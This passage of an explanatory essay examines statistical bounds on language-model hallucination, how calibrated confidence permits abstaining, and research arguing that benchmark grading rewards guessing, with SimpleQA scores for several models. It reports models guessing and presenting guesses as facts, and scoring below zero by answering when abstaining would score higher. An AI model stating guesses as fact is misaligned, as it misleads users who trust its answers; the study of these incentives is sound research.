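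Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. Any particular unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/U. If a model gives unseen statements a total probability of g, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of false statements ≥ g × (1 − K/(δU)).

With 15,000 true statements, a billion unseen ones and δ = 0.01, at least 4.99% of the statements written by a model that innovates 5% of the time are false. A model that spreads its guesses widely rarely produces a true statement, and one that always makes the same guess has almost certainly picked a false one. More training documents don't help as long as the model keeps innovating. This bound does not need the assumption of equal expected frequencies, whereas Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless without it for a large enough training set.

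New statements and false statements are nearly the same here because the assumptions exclude anything a model could infer. Real models write correct sums and summaries that were not in their training data. Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But they counted an output as a hallucination if it could not pass for a review, so the experiment is better evidence about nonsensical text than about false factual claims.

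### Calibrated confidence is compatible with abstaining

When the birthday model guesses "7 March" for an unknown person, its confidence is 1/365. About one in 365 of these guesses is right, so the model's confidence is calibrated even though nearly all its statements are false. The harm comes from presenting the guesses as facts.

A program can use this confidence to decide when to answer. Suppose a model has a calibrated confidence of 0.99 on 600 questions, 0.80 on 200 and 1/365 on another 200. The table gives the expected results for different confidence thresholds.

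| Answers only if confidence exceeds | Questions answered | Right | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 755 | 245 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 754 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 594 | 6 |

When a program abstains on questions below a confidence threshold, the confidence of its remaining answers is still calibrated, because removing the questions at one level of confidence does not change the accuracy at another. But "I don't know" is now far more common in the output than in the training text, so the program is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Abstaining removes all false statements only if the program abstains on every question it could get wrong. With any lower threshold, it makes some errors but also gives more right answers.

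Writers on the theorem do not always distinguish the two senses of calibration. Miao and Kearns first describe calibration as a match between a statement's probability and the share of statements with that probability that are factual, then measure the probabilities of texts. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's GPT-4 chart as consistent with their theory, but note that it concerns a multiple-choice test. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that models which don't hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated". This is true of the text these models write, but the models' confidence in answers can still be well calibrated.

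### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors. Such grading favours guessing over abstaining, as does rewarding only right answers during training.

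They propose telling the model how the benchmark will score it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 0.6 chance has −0.6, so the model should give the first and withhold the second. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Unlike the rewards for stated confidence, this scoring requires only a decision to answer or abstain.

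On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, it averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. When the prompt set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

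Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. A model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
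| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models but raises every score that includes a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps when the prompt states that there is no penalty, but in that case they changed the method so that the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

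With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were overconfident about when to answer. The experiment shows which methods a benchmark favours, but it did not involve training models under different grading rules. The claim that grading makes hallucinations persist therefore still rests on the argument about incentives.

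### Objections to the idealized setting

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in training text drawn from much of the web. Their reasons are that developers remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Minutes of local meetings, for example, contain many details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

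Real facts also overlap and partly follow patterns. For example, a model may correctly guess the lunch of somebody who eats the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns by multiplying one of the error terms, but strong patterns make the bound useless. They also acknowledge that documents with several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound would not apply.

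Document search gives a model facts it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the searchable documents as part of the training text. A model that goes beyond this combined text is still innovating, so their result would still apply.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse. A model may have only enough information to place a birthday in autumn. That answer would be true and useful, but a benchmark that requires the exact date would score it no higher than a wrong guess.
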